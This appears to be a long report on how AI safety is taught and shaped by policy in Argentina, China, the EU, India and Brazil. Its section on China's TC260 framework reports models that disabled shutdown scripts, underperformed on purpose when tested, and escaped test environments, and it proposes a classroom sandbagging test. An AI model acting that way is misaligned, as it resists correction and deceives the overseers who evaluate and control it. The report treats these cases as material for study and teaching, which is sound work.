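In Buenos Aires, a free course that ran from March to June 2025 used the Atlas for its alignment half and BlueDot's material for its governance half. A project called Boske, rather than a university, organised it. Boske's *Welcome to the Safe AI Buenos Aires Course* offered eight weeks of teaching, an optional four-week project and a certificate for LinkedIn. It described the alignment track as the work of experts from OpenAI, Cambridge and CeSIA, but the credits in the Atlas mention neither OpenAI nor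 Cambridge.

Boske taught in English with "additional language support", which might have meant anything from a bilingual discussion leader to a translation program. Mandarin was the first choice for a translation of the *AI Safety Atlas* textbook, and there were volunteers for French, German and Portuguese. However, Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Safety Atlas* (2025), a directory entry last updated in July 2026, still lists English as the only language. The Turing Seminar in Paris is officially taught in French, so its students may well hear lectures in French and prepare for them in English.

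### Out of date or out of reach

Keeping such a book current takes a lot of work even in one language. The Atlas team, which had one full-time member, expected a thorough update to take at least 20 hours per section. With three to five sections in each of nine chapters, that makes 540 to 900 hours, or 14 to 23 weeks of full-time work. A translator who waited for the finished text would start about four months after the update began, and by then the first chapters might need updating again.

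Every new or revised translation also costs money. One version of the team's budget included a professional Chinese translation and set aside €32,400 for all outside contractors, some of whom would have worked on teaching and software, so the translation would have cost less than €54 a page. An average chapter is about 67 pages long, so retranslating one after a major revision could cost up to €3,600 in each language, which is a lot for volunteers, though not for a university.

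Lecturers who assign the English papers avoid the delay and can discuss a result in the week it comes out, but students who read English slowly must spend much longer on the reading. For a course with ten readings of 8,000 words each, a student who reads 250 words a minute needs a little over five hours, and one who reads 100 words a minute needs more than 13. The slower reader may understand the mathematics just as well but will have less time to think about it, and is less likely to speak in class. Some students never enrol, because programmes like the one at BAISH require good English.

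Another weakness of relying on one translated textbook is that readers can't easily check it. Alejandro Acelas, who was planning to use the Atlas's chapter on risks for a bootcamp, found a talk based on the chapter clear but objected to how the talk summarised two biology studies. In one, a chatbot had given students a plan for obtaining a dangerous pathogen. The talk left out that such plans contained mistakes that would make them fail. A lecturer with good English can find this in the original study, but a student who has only the translation has to trust the summary.

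Translators' time is probably best spent on material that goes out of date slowly. Omohundro's argument, the off-switch problem and Goodhart's law will need few changes in the next five years, while a list of current jailbreaks may need replacing before the translation is finished. For recent results, a lecturer could write a one-page summary in the local language and leave the paper in English for those who want it.

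### What machine translation changes

There is little published evidence on machine translation of AI safety courses. The Atlas team wrote in 2025 that AI tools could produce basic translations but that the quality was not always high, and gave no test results. Models have improved since then, so the team's judgement may be too pessimistic.

The clearest gain is speed. A program can translate a revised chapter in minutes, so a French or Portuguese version no longer has to lag months behind the English. Somebody still has to check the translation, but a specialist reading ten pages an hour could get through the whole Atlas in about 60 hours, and would then need to reread only the parts that changed.

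Translations are hard to check because the most likely mistakes are in sentences that read fluently. One common method is to translate the text back and compare it with the original. Suppose a chapter uses "safety" 80 times and "security" 20 times, and a program translates both as *anquan*. If a second program translates every *anquan* back as "safety", the result will read well and be right 80% of the time, but it will be wrong in all 20 places where the chapter is about attackers.

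A glossary would prevent some of this. The lecturer could tell the program to use *anquan* for safety and Zhao's *anbao* for security, then search the output for both. A glossary would not help with errors in the source. If a program faithfully translated the slip in the Peking survey, English readers would see the claim that misaligned AI systems seek rights, and only those who knew the subject would suspect a misprint.

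Students can also translate the readings themselves, which probably improves access more than any official edition because it works for every paper and costs little or nothing. But they may end up with different translations of terms such as "scalable oversight". Printing the English term beside the Chinese one, as Ji and colleagues do, would at least help them find the same passage. Translating the readings also does little for students who have to take the exam in English, as on India's national course.

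A lecturer with two parallel classes could compare how well students understand a chapter in English and in machine translation by giving one version to each class and asking both the same questions in their own language. If the class with the translation did better overall but confused safety with security more often, the lecturer would know to use the translation and explain those two terms first.

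## How Chinese state policy reaches the curriculum

Chinese universities choose most of the textbooks for their technical courses, but they can't open a degree programme without the state's approval. The state also influences teaching by requiring certain courses, paying for research and setting standards that graduates' future employers have to meet. Any of these could bring a national statement about AI safety into a lecture, though there is little evidence that this has happened.

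### The Politburo session

On 25 April 2025, the Politburo, the two dozen or so officials at the top of the Chinese Communist Party, held a study session on AI. Zheng Nanning, an AI researcher at Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave the lecture. Xi Jinping then called for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable". He also wanted AI education at every stage of schooling and for the general public.

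"Safe, reliable and controllable" is a well-known slogan. In its newsletter *AI Safety in China #20* (2025), Concordia AI, which follows Chinese AI safety policy, interprets the slogan's use in another official's essay as a sign of concern about loss of control.

Xi's request about education reappears almost word for word in an action plan that the education ministry and four other government bodies issued in April 2026. The plan aims to make AI a basic course at universities and adds it to the qualifying exams for teachers, according to *学科简报* ("Subject Briefing", 2026), a college library's bulletin. The request about monitoring, warning and response reappears in *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which TC260, a cybersecurity standards committee, drafted under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator.

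Such close repetition is good evidence that officials were following the speech. But different officials handled education and safety. The bulletin's short summary of the education plan doesn't mention safety or ethics, though the full plan may cover both. TC260 has no authority over degrees. A university that wants to teach AI safety therefore has to combine the two policies itself.

### What is in the catalogue of majors

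The education ministry controls teaching most firmly through its yearly catalogue of undergraduate majors. Universities use the catalogue to set up programmes, admit students and award degrees, according to the notes in *普通高等学校本科专业目录（2025年）* (2025) ("Catalogue of Undergraduate Majors"). The yearly application round normally starts in July, a ministry official explains in a report on zgm.cn (2025). Universities apply, the ministry publishes the applications for comment, and a review follows. For most majors already in the catalogue, the ministry only registers new programmes. It must approve majors that are new to the catalogue and existing ones that it controls for reasons such as national security. Cyberspace security is one of the controlled majors.

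The catalogue can change quickly when the leadership wants a subject taught. In December 2023, the Party's annual economic conference named the "low-altitude economy", which covers drones and other low-flying aircraft, as a strategic industry. In April 2025, the ministry used a new fast track to start a major in low-altitude technology at Beihang and five other universities, as Gao (高, 2025) reported for state television in *本科新专业+29 今年高考就可以报名*. By that August, 20 months after the conference, another 120 universities had applied to offer it, according to the news site Huanqiu (环球网, 2025) in *培养低空经济人才!120所高校拟增设低空技术与工程专业*.

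AI safety has had no such success so far. The 2026 catalogue added 38 majors, for a total of 883, according to *China Adds 38 New College Majors, Including Embodied AI and Low-Altitude Economy* (Lin, 2026). News reports, including *38 new majors added in cutting-edge fields* (Zou, 2026) and one from 网易 (2026), together name 13 of the 38. These include embodied intelligence (AI that controls robots and other machines), agricultural robotics and commercial AI, but none is on AI safety or security. One of the other 25 could still be on the subject, although such a major would probably have attracted attention.

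The August 2025 list of proposed programmes gives some idea of what universities themselves wanted. Huanqiu reported 869 proposals for 239 different majors, while the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai universities to add 21 new undergraduate majors* (2025) gives a total of 863. Cyberspace security was the second most proposed major, with 56 proposals, and sports training was third, with 42. The top three majors account for 218 proposals, and a single proposal for AI safety could easily be among the remaining 650 or so.

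The 56 proposed cyberspace security programmes probably matter more for AI safety than any new name would. If the ministry approves them, many may teach attacks on AI systems, as Zhejiang University's security laboratory does, and their students would be more likely to learn about data poisoning than about scalable oversight.

A lecturer doesn't need a new major to teach AI safety. The alignment course at Peking University, for example, is open to students on existing degrees. China's five-year plan for 2026–2030 also calls for universities to add majors in AI and computer chips at exceptional speed, as Chen Hongping (陈, 2026) notes in a commentary on the catalogue. That should produce more students who can follow a technical safety course, though their university may not offer one.

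### A course for every student

Zhejiang University has required new undergraduates to take an introductory AI course since 2024. A compulsory course can reach far more students than an elective. If a university admits 6,000 students a year and its compulsory course includes one 90-minute session on safety, those students spend 9,000 hours on the subject in total, almost twice as many as 100 students spend on a 48-hour elective. It is unclear whether Zhejiang's compulsory course has such a session. Ji's unit on attacks is in a different course, on connected devices, which most of the university's students will never take.

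Much of the national policy on AI in education concerns AI as a teaching tool. In a paper on governing technology in education, Huang Ronghuai (黄, 2026) cites a national education plan that calls for AI to help transform education, and a State Council document that calls for AI in every part of teaching. A university could satisfy both by using a chatbot to mark essays, without teaching students how chatbots fail. Sheehan and Singer found that the 2025 version of TC260's framework warns that such tools may weaken students' ability to learn independently.

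Ethics has firmer official backing. In 2022, the Party and the government issued guidelines on the ethics of science and technology, which call for ethics to be an important part of relevant degrees and encourage universities to offer courses in it. The guidelines cover medicine and the life sciences as well as AI, so a university could follow them with a course on gene editing. They also don't require universities to offer a separate ethics course.

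### Textbooks and grants

The ministry requires centrally written textbooks for political theory and for some courses in the humanities and social sciences, but it mostly just recommends books for engineering. Official approval might lead more lecturers to use Fang's textbook or Fudan's, but nothing suggests that either is compulsory.

Research funding can change a course without any decision about teaching. If a state grant paid for the research behind Zhejiang's new robot slides, for example, it also helped to update the lecture. Showing that policy was behind the slides would require matching such a grant to a government call for proposals on robot security.

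### Rules for future employers

Since September 2025, Chinese rules have required labels on AI-generated content. Some labels are for the audience, such as a caption on a video. Others are stored in the file's metadata, which people don't normally see, and identify the service that produced the content. The rules encourage watermarks but don't require them.

Engineers need to know how these methods fail. A picture loses its metadata when someone takes a screenshot of it, and so does a paragraph when someone copies it into a message. A watermark in the choice of words would stay with the copied paragraph, so the rules give students in Beijing a practical reason to learn the watermark test in Wang and colleagues' lecture. The rules may not be why the lecture includes the test, though, since students at Saarland University in Germany study it too.

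China's national standard for generative AI services creates a need for people who can design tests. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks and update it at least once a month, according to China Media Project. They must also file a model with the Cyberspace Administration of China before they can legally launch it.

If a company spread 2,000 questions evenly across the risks, each would get about 65. A model that fails 4.5% of questions about one risk would still pass all 65 about one time in 20. If users asked it a million questions about that risk each month, it would give 45,000 bad answers. A student who can do this calculation will know that a perfect score doesn't prove a model is safe.

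Security courses also match some needs that officials describe. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on a national radio website, Wang Zhiwei, who works at a CAC technical centre, says China lacks regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' safeguards. The Zhejiang unit and the Fudan textbook already cover much of this.

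In April 2026, China's market regulator and education ministry linked standards more directly to teaching. They published the first list of pilot programmes that combine degree subjects with education about standards, according to *高校改革与发展参考* (2026), a university planning bulletin. The bulletin's headline doesn't show whether any of the pilots concern AI.

Other links are weaker than they look. A centre belonging to the education ministry helped to draft a guide to securing AI applications, which TC260's secretariat (2026) published for comment in January. But the centre manages information systems, and the other drafters include two banks and a broadcasting institute. The centre probably took part because schools and universities use AI, not because anyone planned to teach the guide.

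### The framework's three versions

TC260 has published a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* interprets the updates as a way for the CAC to keep its influence without rushing out new binding laws. In 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a state television interview, Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law in Beijing, says regulators can measure companies against the framework even though it isn't binding.

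*How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes how the first two versions of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework treated loss of control. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, covers the risk levels that TC260 added in 2025.

| Version | Loss of control | Some other changes |
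|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2024) | Future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and seek power | First version |
| 2.0 (2025) | A sudden leap in intelligence might come first; preventing loss of control becomes a principle | Five levels of risk |
| 3.0 (2026) | Models have already resisted shutdown and hidden their abilities | Separate sections on agents and robots |

Version 3.0 treats loss of control partly as a present problem. TC260 cites industry reports of models that changed or disabled a shutdown script to continue a task. Other models recognised that they were being tested and did worse on purpose, and some escaped test environments and broke into real outside systems. TC260 warns in the preface that AI may improve itself faster than people can predict or control.

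These reports would make good laboratory exercises. Students could test for deliberate underperformance by giving a model 200 ordinary biology questions and 200 equally difficult ones that they describe as a test of dangerous abilities. If the model got 160 right in the ordinary set and 100 in the other, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. The students would still have to check whether the description had confused the model or made it refuse.

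TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) recommends that AI safety education develop alongside AI as an academic discipline, and that universities and research institutes train people to design, build and govern safe systems. This is the framework's clearest advice on training people. Version 3.0 has no separate heading for education or training, though advice on them would probably fit in its section on improving "governance capacity". Advice in either version would not oblige a university to open a course.

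### Influence, or just the same words?

Since 2020, China's education ministry has required lecturers in every subject, including engineering, to build political and moral education into their courses. Wang and colleagues' lecture on large-model safety opens with a quotation from Xi, which may reflect this general requirement more than any policy on AI. Most of the rest of the lecture would be familiar to a computer scientist in Europe.

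TC260's separate section on robots and Zhejiang's new robot slides both date from 2026. But the slides cite the lecturer's own research, and robots that run on large models were becoming more common anyway. Officials and lecturers could easily have responded to the same technology without copying each other.

Academics also help to write policy documents. Tsinghua and Shanghai Jiao Tong universities worked with several companies and a research institute of China's police ministry on a white paper about securing AI agents, according to Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *First White Paper on AI Agent Security Governance* (2025). Yan Hongxiu, the philosopher who lectures on alignment at Shanghai Jiao Tong, is listed as an expert adviser on a Fudan University report (2026) about risk and ethics in an age of superintelligence. So when a lecture uses the same terms as an official document, the lecturer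 may have helped to choose them.

The best-documented influence of state policy is therefore on which degrees exist and which courses are compulsory. A faculty decision that cited a national plan, or a syllabus that assigned TC260's framework, would be much better evidence of influence on the content of safety lectures than a shared slogan.

### Political control and severe risks

China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, argues that the official concept of *anquan* puts the Party's political security first. The first category of risks in the national standard is violations of the Party's official "core socialist values", which includes undermining national unity. Sample test questions, partly written by a body that helped draft the standard, present advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

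The organisation also asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek recommended none and replied that the government was working hard to protect the culture. Alibaba's model recommended some but also promoted government initiatives. The test was very small, and the sample questions are a commercial supplement to the standard, not part of it. The main criticism doesn't depend on either, because the standard itself contains the political categories and companies have to satisfy the CAC before launching a model.

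Concordia AI's newsletters show that officials and scholars also take severe risks seriously. Concordia AI (2026) reported in September that the CAC had raised loss of control and the biological risks of AI. TC260 has set up a working group on AI safety and published a 90-page report on agents, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The report mostly covers near-term problems such as data leaks, but it includes limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

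Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua met foreign scientists in London in April 2026 for talks on AI-driven attacks, according to an announcement from Zhang's institute (清华大学智能产业研究院, *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害*, 2026). The participants warned in a joint statement that, within a year, groups with little technical skill might gain some of the cyberattack abilities of states.

Concordia AI also reports evidence that these concerns are given limited weight. *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that artificial general intelligence could escape control but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the risk unlikely in the near term. *AI Safety in China #21* reports that China's first national standards on AI security address current harms, not the risks of the most advanced models.

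The two accounts are compatible because they are mostly about different documents. Political content is central to the standard that companies must meet before a launch, while the fullest warnings about loss of control are in a voluntary framework. This gap has narrowed a little. The Straits Times reports that in May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines that require developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour by agents, and that leave final decisions to users.

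China Media Project's argument implies that students who take "AI safety" jobs at Chinese companies may do a good deal of political testing. This uses many of the same methods as testing for other risks, such as writing questions, collecting answers and counting refusals. A model could earn one point for refusing to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen and another for refusing to recommend a Uyghur cultural programme. A student who has learned only to calculate the score can't tell which refusal protects the public. A lecturer in China might find it difficult to assign that comparison, but students anywhere can make it by reading the list of risks and asking whom a refusal would protect in each case.

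Concordia AI's evidence is more encouraging for a student who wants to study deception or loss of control. A master's student proposing a thesis on models that disable their shutdown scripts can now cite an official Chinese document that describes the problem, which may help persuade a cautious supervisor. A job doing the same work may be harder to find, because companies have a stronger reason to hire people for tests they must pass before a launch.

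## How policy in the EU, India and Latin America reaches universities

The European Union regulates AI in all 27 of its member states but has very little say over what their universities teach. Article 165 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union leaves the content of teaching to the member states and rules out harmonising their education laws. The EU therefore can't do what China's education ministry does with its catalogue of majors. It does require organisations to train their staff, and it also pays for courses and hires graduates.

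### The duty of AI literacy

The training duty is in Article 4 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, and has applied since February 2025. It binds providers, which put AI systems on the market or into service under their own name, and deployers, which use AI systems in their work. The legal text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* includes public bodies in both groups. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills and knowledge people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms.

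The duty is weaker than it was. The table compares three versions of it: the original wording, quoted in Whittaker's *AI literacy*; a proposal, described in Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*; and the final text, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

| Version | What providers and deployers must do |
|---|---|
| Original Act | Take measures to ensure, as far as they can, a "sufficient level" of AI literacy |
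| Proposal, November 2025 | Nothing compulsory; encouragement would replace the duty |
| In force since 27 July 2026 | Take measures to support AI literacy, without having to guarantee any individual's level |

A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls the revised duty an obligation of means. If a hospital trains 50 nurses to use a program that ranks emergency patients, and two of them still can't say when the program is likely to be wrong, the hospital hasn't broken Article 4 for that reason alone, but it would have if it had done nothing to train them. The EU said it made the change because the stricter duty burdened companies, particularly small ones.

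Under the EU AI Act, a university is a deployer if its lecturers use an AI program to mark essays. It then has to support the AI literacy of those lecturers, and of any doctoral student who runs the program for them. The Act's definition of AI literacy also mentions "affected persons", such as the students who wrote the essays, but the duty in Article 4 doesn't extend to them. Systems that a laboratory develops and uses only for research fall outside the Act. A university could train all its employees without changing what it teaches students.

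The duty doesn't specify what the training must contain either. The European Commission, the EU's executive, confirmed this in 2025 guidance, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Publishes Q&A on AI Literacy*. The amended article calls for a board of member states' representatives to recommend common objectives. The regulation suggests two existing frameworks as models, one for citizens in general and one for primary and secondary schools. The EU adopted the regulation under its powers over the internal market, which would be a poor legal basis for telling universities what computing students must learn.

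Article 4 of the EU AI Act has come closest to affecting universities in Germany. AI Campus, an online learning platform, offers free courses to help organisations comply, including one called "EU AI Act Essentials". Its announcement about Article 4, *EU AI Act* (2026), also mentions a project it works on to strengthen AI skills at universities. But the money comes from the German research ministry. Someone can also understand the Act well without knowing how RLHF works. Article 4 will probably do more for short courses for employees than for degrees, because employers are the ones who have to act on it.

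### Degrees and doctorates with EU money

The EU funded a master's degree called Human Centred Artificial Intelligence (HCAIM) through its Connecting Europe Facility. Universities in Dublin, Utrecht, Naples and Budapest developed it with research centres and small companies. HaDEA's *European specialised masters* (2022), a notice from the EU agency that manages such grants, announced a one-year programme starting that September. Censorii's *Master in Human Centred Artificial Intelligence (HCAIM)* gives the length as two years, so the universities may have adopted different formats.

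The EU's influence went beyond funding. Censorii describes the graduates as AI architects who apply AI responsibly, "in line with the vision of the European Union". Course descriptions rarely acknowledge a policy so openly, and nothing as clear exists for the Chinese safety lectures.

Most of the content fits the responsibility framing. The module on trustworthy AI covers explanations of model outputs, privacy, security and robustness, and risk, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *HCAIM Trustworthy AI*. Students apply auditing frameworks in one practical session. Héder, of the Budapest University of Technology and Economics, adds bias, "algorithmic justice" and the singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI improves itself beyond human understanding. Censorii mentions the danger of losing control over complex systems, but the module's outline has no part on alignment.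 Graduates should be able to audit a bank's loan model, but they may have discussed superintelligence without learning any method for supervising it.

The degree seems to have outlasted its launch funding, since it still appears in slides from Budapest (BME, 2026), now together with a data science programme. The degree's teaching materials are free online, so a lecturer in Zagreb could reuse the auditing session without applying for a grant.

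HCAIM was one of four master's programmes that the EU supported in this way. Another, at the University of Pavia in Italy, teaches explainable AI to health care workers and is worth 90 credits, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. The EU's Erasmus Mundus scheme will add 37 joint master's degrees in September 2027. The European Commission lists 11 as examples, including "Law, Data and Artificial Intelligence", but none of the 11 has "safety" in its title.

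EU research money has gone more directly to technical AI safety. ELSA, the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI, was a network of 26 institutions and companies that ran from September 2022 to August 2026. The EU contributed about €7.5 million, and Britain and Switzerland another €2.5 million, according to ELLIS's *10 million euros of funding*. Besides research, the network had a programme for doctoral students and postdocs, which CORDIS's *European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI* lists as one of the network's three pillars. More than 300 people applied to the doctoral programme to work on ELSA's topics (ELSA (2026)), which indicates interest rather than how many people the programme trained.

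CISPA, a security research centre in Saarbrücken, coordinated ELSA. The Saarland seminar on language model safety took place in the same city, but this doesn't show that ELSA paid for any of it. The best-documented EU funding for alignment in the narrower sense went to some of the ML4Good bootcamps, which carry no university credit.

### Jobs at the AI Office

The EU also affects teaching indirectly by creating work for people who can test models. The Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. From August 2026 it could require developers to provide information and, where necessary, access to their models, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

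The EU's AI Office expects to fill about 40 contract posts during 2027, if the budget allows, according to the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026). Contracts start at one year and can run for up to six. The posts are for lawyers, paralegals and operations staff as well as technology specialists, so people who test models will fill far fewer than 40 of them.

The Commission lists ten kinds of technology specialist. One of them, the "AI Safety Specialist", should know about some of the following: model evaluations, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), interpretability, alignment, data poisoning, prompt injection and jailbreaks. Other specialists work on particular dangers, including loss of control. These topics closely match the module description at Tübingen. A Zhejiang student would recognise the attacks but know much less about the rest.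 An HCAIM student would be better prepared for the risk assessment that the Commission also wants.

A regulator needs such people because a developer's figures can be accurate and still mislead. Suppose a company reports that a known jailbreak works in only 2% of attempts. If each attempt is independent, someone who can try 100 times has a chance of 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, of succeeding at least once. If the company blocks an account after five failures, the chance per account falls to about 10%. But someone who can open 20 accounts can still make 100 attempts, which brings the chance back to 87%. A good tester would ask how hard it is to open an account, which the 2% figure doesn't measure.

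The office is a small source of jobs. Agence Europe reported that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety in 2026. If a quarter of the new posts went to safety specialists, that would be ten jobs, half the number of places on RWTH Aachen's safety seminar. Companies that have to meet the office's requirements will also need testers, probably many more than the office will, but there seems to be no reliable count.

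The EU AI Office has had trouble finding staff despite recruiting 27 technology specialists in two early rounds, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Applicants must be EU citizens, pass a general selection test and accept a temporary contract in Brussels, and new university courses would not change these requirements. The Commission also doesn't ask for a degree or a credit in AI safety, so an engineer who learned to test models at work could apply. EU policy created these posts, but it is hard to find a university course that was opened because of them.

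### India's safety institute and its partners

India's government has built its AI safety institute around universities. The Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser describes the IndiaAI Safety Institute, which the government announced in January 2025, as a hub with partner research institutions and companies. Under the call for partners from IndiaAI, the government's AI programme, each partner sets up a "cell" to do part of the institute's technical work. Applications closed in June 2025, according to fundsforNGOs, but it is unclear which institutions the government chose.

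This design could bring safety testing into universities faster than a separate government laboratory would. If a cell tested a Hindi chatbot for dangerous medical advice, its staff could teach a class the following week using the test questions and the mistakes they made in writing them. The institute's tasks also include training programmes for "key stakeholders", which could include students but could as easily mean officials or company managers.

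Research grants are better documented. IndiaAI chose eight projects in a first round, on themes such as machine unlearning, bias, explainable AI and algorithm auditing, according to a parliamentary answer (Rajya Sabha (2024)). In a second round, it received more than 400 proposals and chose five (Press Information Bureau (2025)). IIT Jodhpur and IIT Madras share one of the five, a system for detecting deepfakes.

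As with Taiwan's model-testing project, students benefit only if the researchers teach what they learn. Unlearning is on IIT Kharagpur's AI safety syllabus and in the national online course, but researchers in many countries study it, so the shared topic is little evidence of the grants' effect. The themes also lean towards responsibility, and none of the eight that the government reported to parliament is scalable oversight or loss of control.

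The India AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 are voluntary. They favour using existing laws over passing a new one for AI, give the safety institute a role in technical advice and testing, and recommend training for officials and the public. A university could cite them in a proposal for a new course, but they don't require it to teach anything.

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. One preparatory event, a conclave on safe and trusted AI, took place at IIT Madras in December 2025. The university's Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI) organised it with IndiaAI, according to the Press Information Bureau's *IIT Madras and IndiaAI Mission to Host Global Conclave* (2025). CeRAI's *IndiaAI Impact Summit 2026* lists the main programme as running from 9 a.m. to 3 p.m. The conclave brought policymakers and researchers to campus but did not offer academic credit.

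### Model curricula and a credit rule

The All India Council for Technical Education (AICTE), which regulates engineering colleges, publishes model curricula that universities can adapt. It prepared one for AI and data science in 2021 and has designed AI courses for mechanical, civil and electrical engineers, according to the Parliament of India. In June 2025 its chair said that AI would enter the model curricula of every technical discipline (Careers360, *AICTE to integrate artificial intelligence in technical disciplines*, 2025). An AI curriculum need not include AI safety, so a civil engineer could learn to predict cracks in a bridge without learning how the prediction might fail.

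A national report on AI skills recommended that every course spend at least 10% of its time on ethical AI, including transparency, fairness and privacy, according to a press article that SFIT Library (2023) reposted. That would be four sessions in a course of 40 one-hour sessions. Mittal and colleagues found no substantial AI ethics content in the great majority of the Indian syllabuses they searched, and most of the syllabuses that did have it gave it only one session. Either the recommendation had little effect in its first two years, or colleges responded in ways that their public syllabuses don't show.

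In December 2025, India's vice-president released new AI curricula at a ceremony held with AICTE and called for the ethical use of AI (Vice-President of India, *Vice-President Addresses the Flagship National Conclave on AI Evolution*, 2025). A ceremonial speech about ethics is weak evidence of what the curricula contain.

AICTE also has the least influence over the institutions where the teaching is most advanced. The Indian Institutes of Technology have their own founding law and design their own courses, so IIT Kharagpur didn't need a model curriculum to teach jailbreaks and scalable oversight. A recommendation from AICTE would matter more to an ordinary engineering college, which may have no one who can teach either topic.

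The most useful policy for such a college is probably a rule about credit. Since 2021, the University Grants Commission (UGC), which regulates universities in general, has let universities give credit for approved online courses, up to 40% of a student's courses in a semester. This rule and the education ministry's funding of NPTEL make it practical for a college to offer Responsible & Safe AI Systems without hiring a specialist.

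That online course is the best Indian example of AI safety teaching that depends on public policy. However, the ministry funds NPTEL as a whole, and the UGC's rule applies equally to courses on other subjects, such as soil mechanics. The two policies made a safety course possible, and three lecturers decided to offer one.

India also funds students directly. IndiaAI awards fellowships to 400 bachelor's and 500 master's students of technology each year, according to another answer in the Parliament of India. The fellowships cover AI in general, so a student might work on jailbreaks or crop disease. Reserving 5% of the fellowships for safety would support 45 students a year, more than three for each of the 13 research projects.

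### Brazil's plan, bill and proposed institute

Brazil launched a national AI plan in 2024, with a budget of about 23 billion reais over several years. About 1.15 billion (5%) was for training and public understanding, and about 5.8 billion was for infrastructure and development. André Carvalho, who heads the University of São Paulo's mathematics and computing institute in São Carlos, complained that the plan supports infrastructure much more than research and training. In Jornal da USP's *USP professor participates in international report on safety in artificial intelligence* (2025), Carvalho argues that people in every field need training in AI, including its risks.

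The 5% of the budget set aside for training comes to 1.15 billion reais. A tenth of 1% of that, 1.15 million reais, would pay several lecturers for a year. It is unclear whether any of the money has paid for teaching on AI safety. The Insper course on AI regulation came before the plan, and the chair in responsible AI in São Paulo began with Google's involvement.

In one documented case, the influence ran from the university to the government. Brazil's science ministry nominated Carvalho to the expert panel for the International AI Safety Report, which the British government published in January 2025. The position gave the Brazilian dean a detailed view of the evidence on general-purpose AI, and Carvalho could now teach from the report, including the points on which its experts disagree.

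Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338/2023, could affect universities in much the same way as the AI Act. The Senate passed it in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. Any changes the deputies make must go back to the Senate. The Senate's version requires organisations to assess the effects of high-risk systems, so they would need people who can do this. The Insper students who designed ways to judge the risks of an AI advertisement practised a simple version of this work.

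ITS Rio, a technology policy institute, proposed the national institute with support from CEBRI, an international relations think tank. Microsoft partly funded the report. The proposed AI Safety and Opportunities Institute would advise but not regulate. Government, companies, universities and civil society would share control of it, whereas governments run the existing safety institutes. The word "opportunities" reflects the report's argument that attention to existential threats may exaggerate the risks of AI and undervalue its development. The institute's Portuguese name raises the usual translation problem, because *segurança* can mean either "safety" or "security".

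The institute's three functions would be research, guidance on good practice, and cooperation. Teaching is not one of them, but the report describes the institute as a "centre of centres" that would connect research groups in Brazil and abroad. India's institute has a similar network of partners, but its tasks explicitly include training.

A company that sells AI has an interest in an institute without regulatory powers, though Microsoft's contribution doesn't make the proposal wrong. Shared control might protect the institute from a change of government, but it might also give companies a say in which of their products it tests. If universities joined, they could ask for the right to publish and teach the test results, including those that embarrass a sponsor.

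National AI policy had little to do with Argentina's best-documented course, Abriola's at UBA, because the university approved the course under its own rules. A lecturer in Brazil who wants to teach the same material could probably start the same way, without waiting for the Chamber of Deputies to vote.
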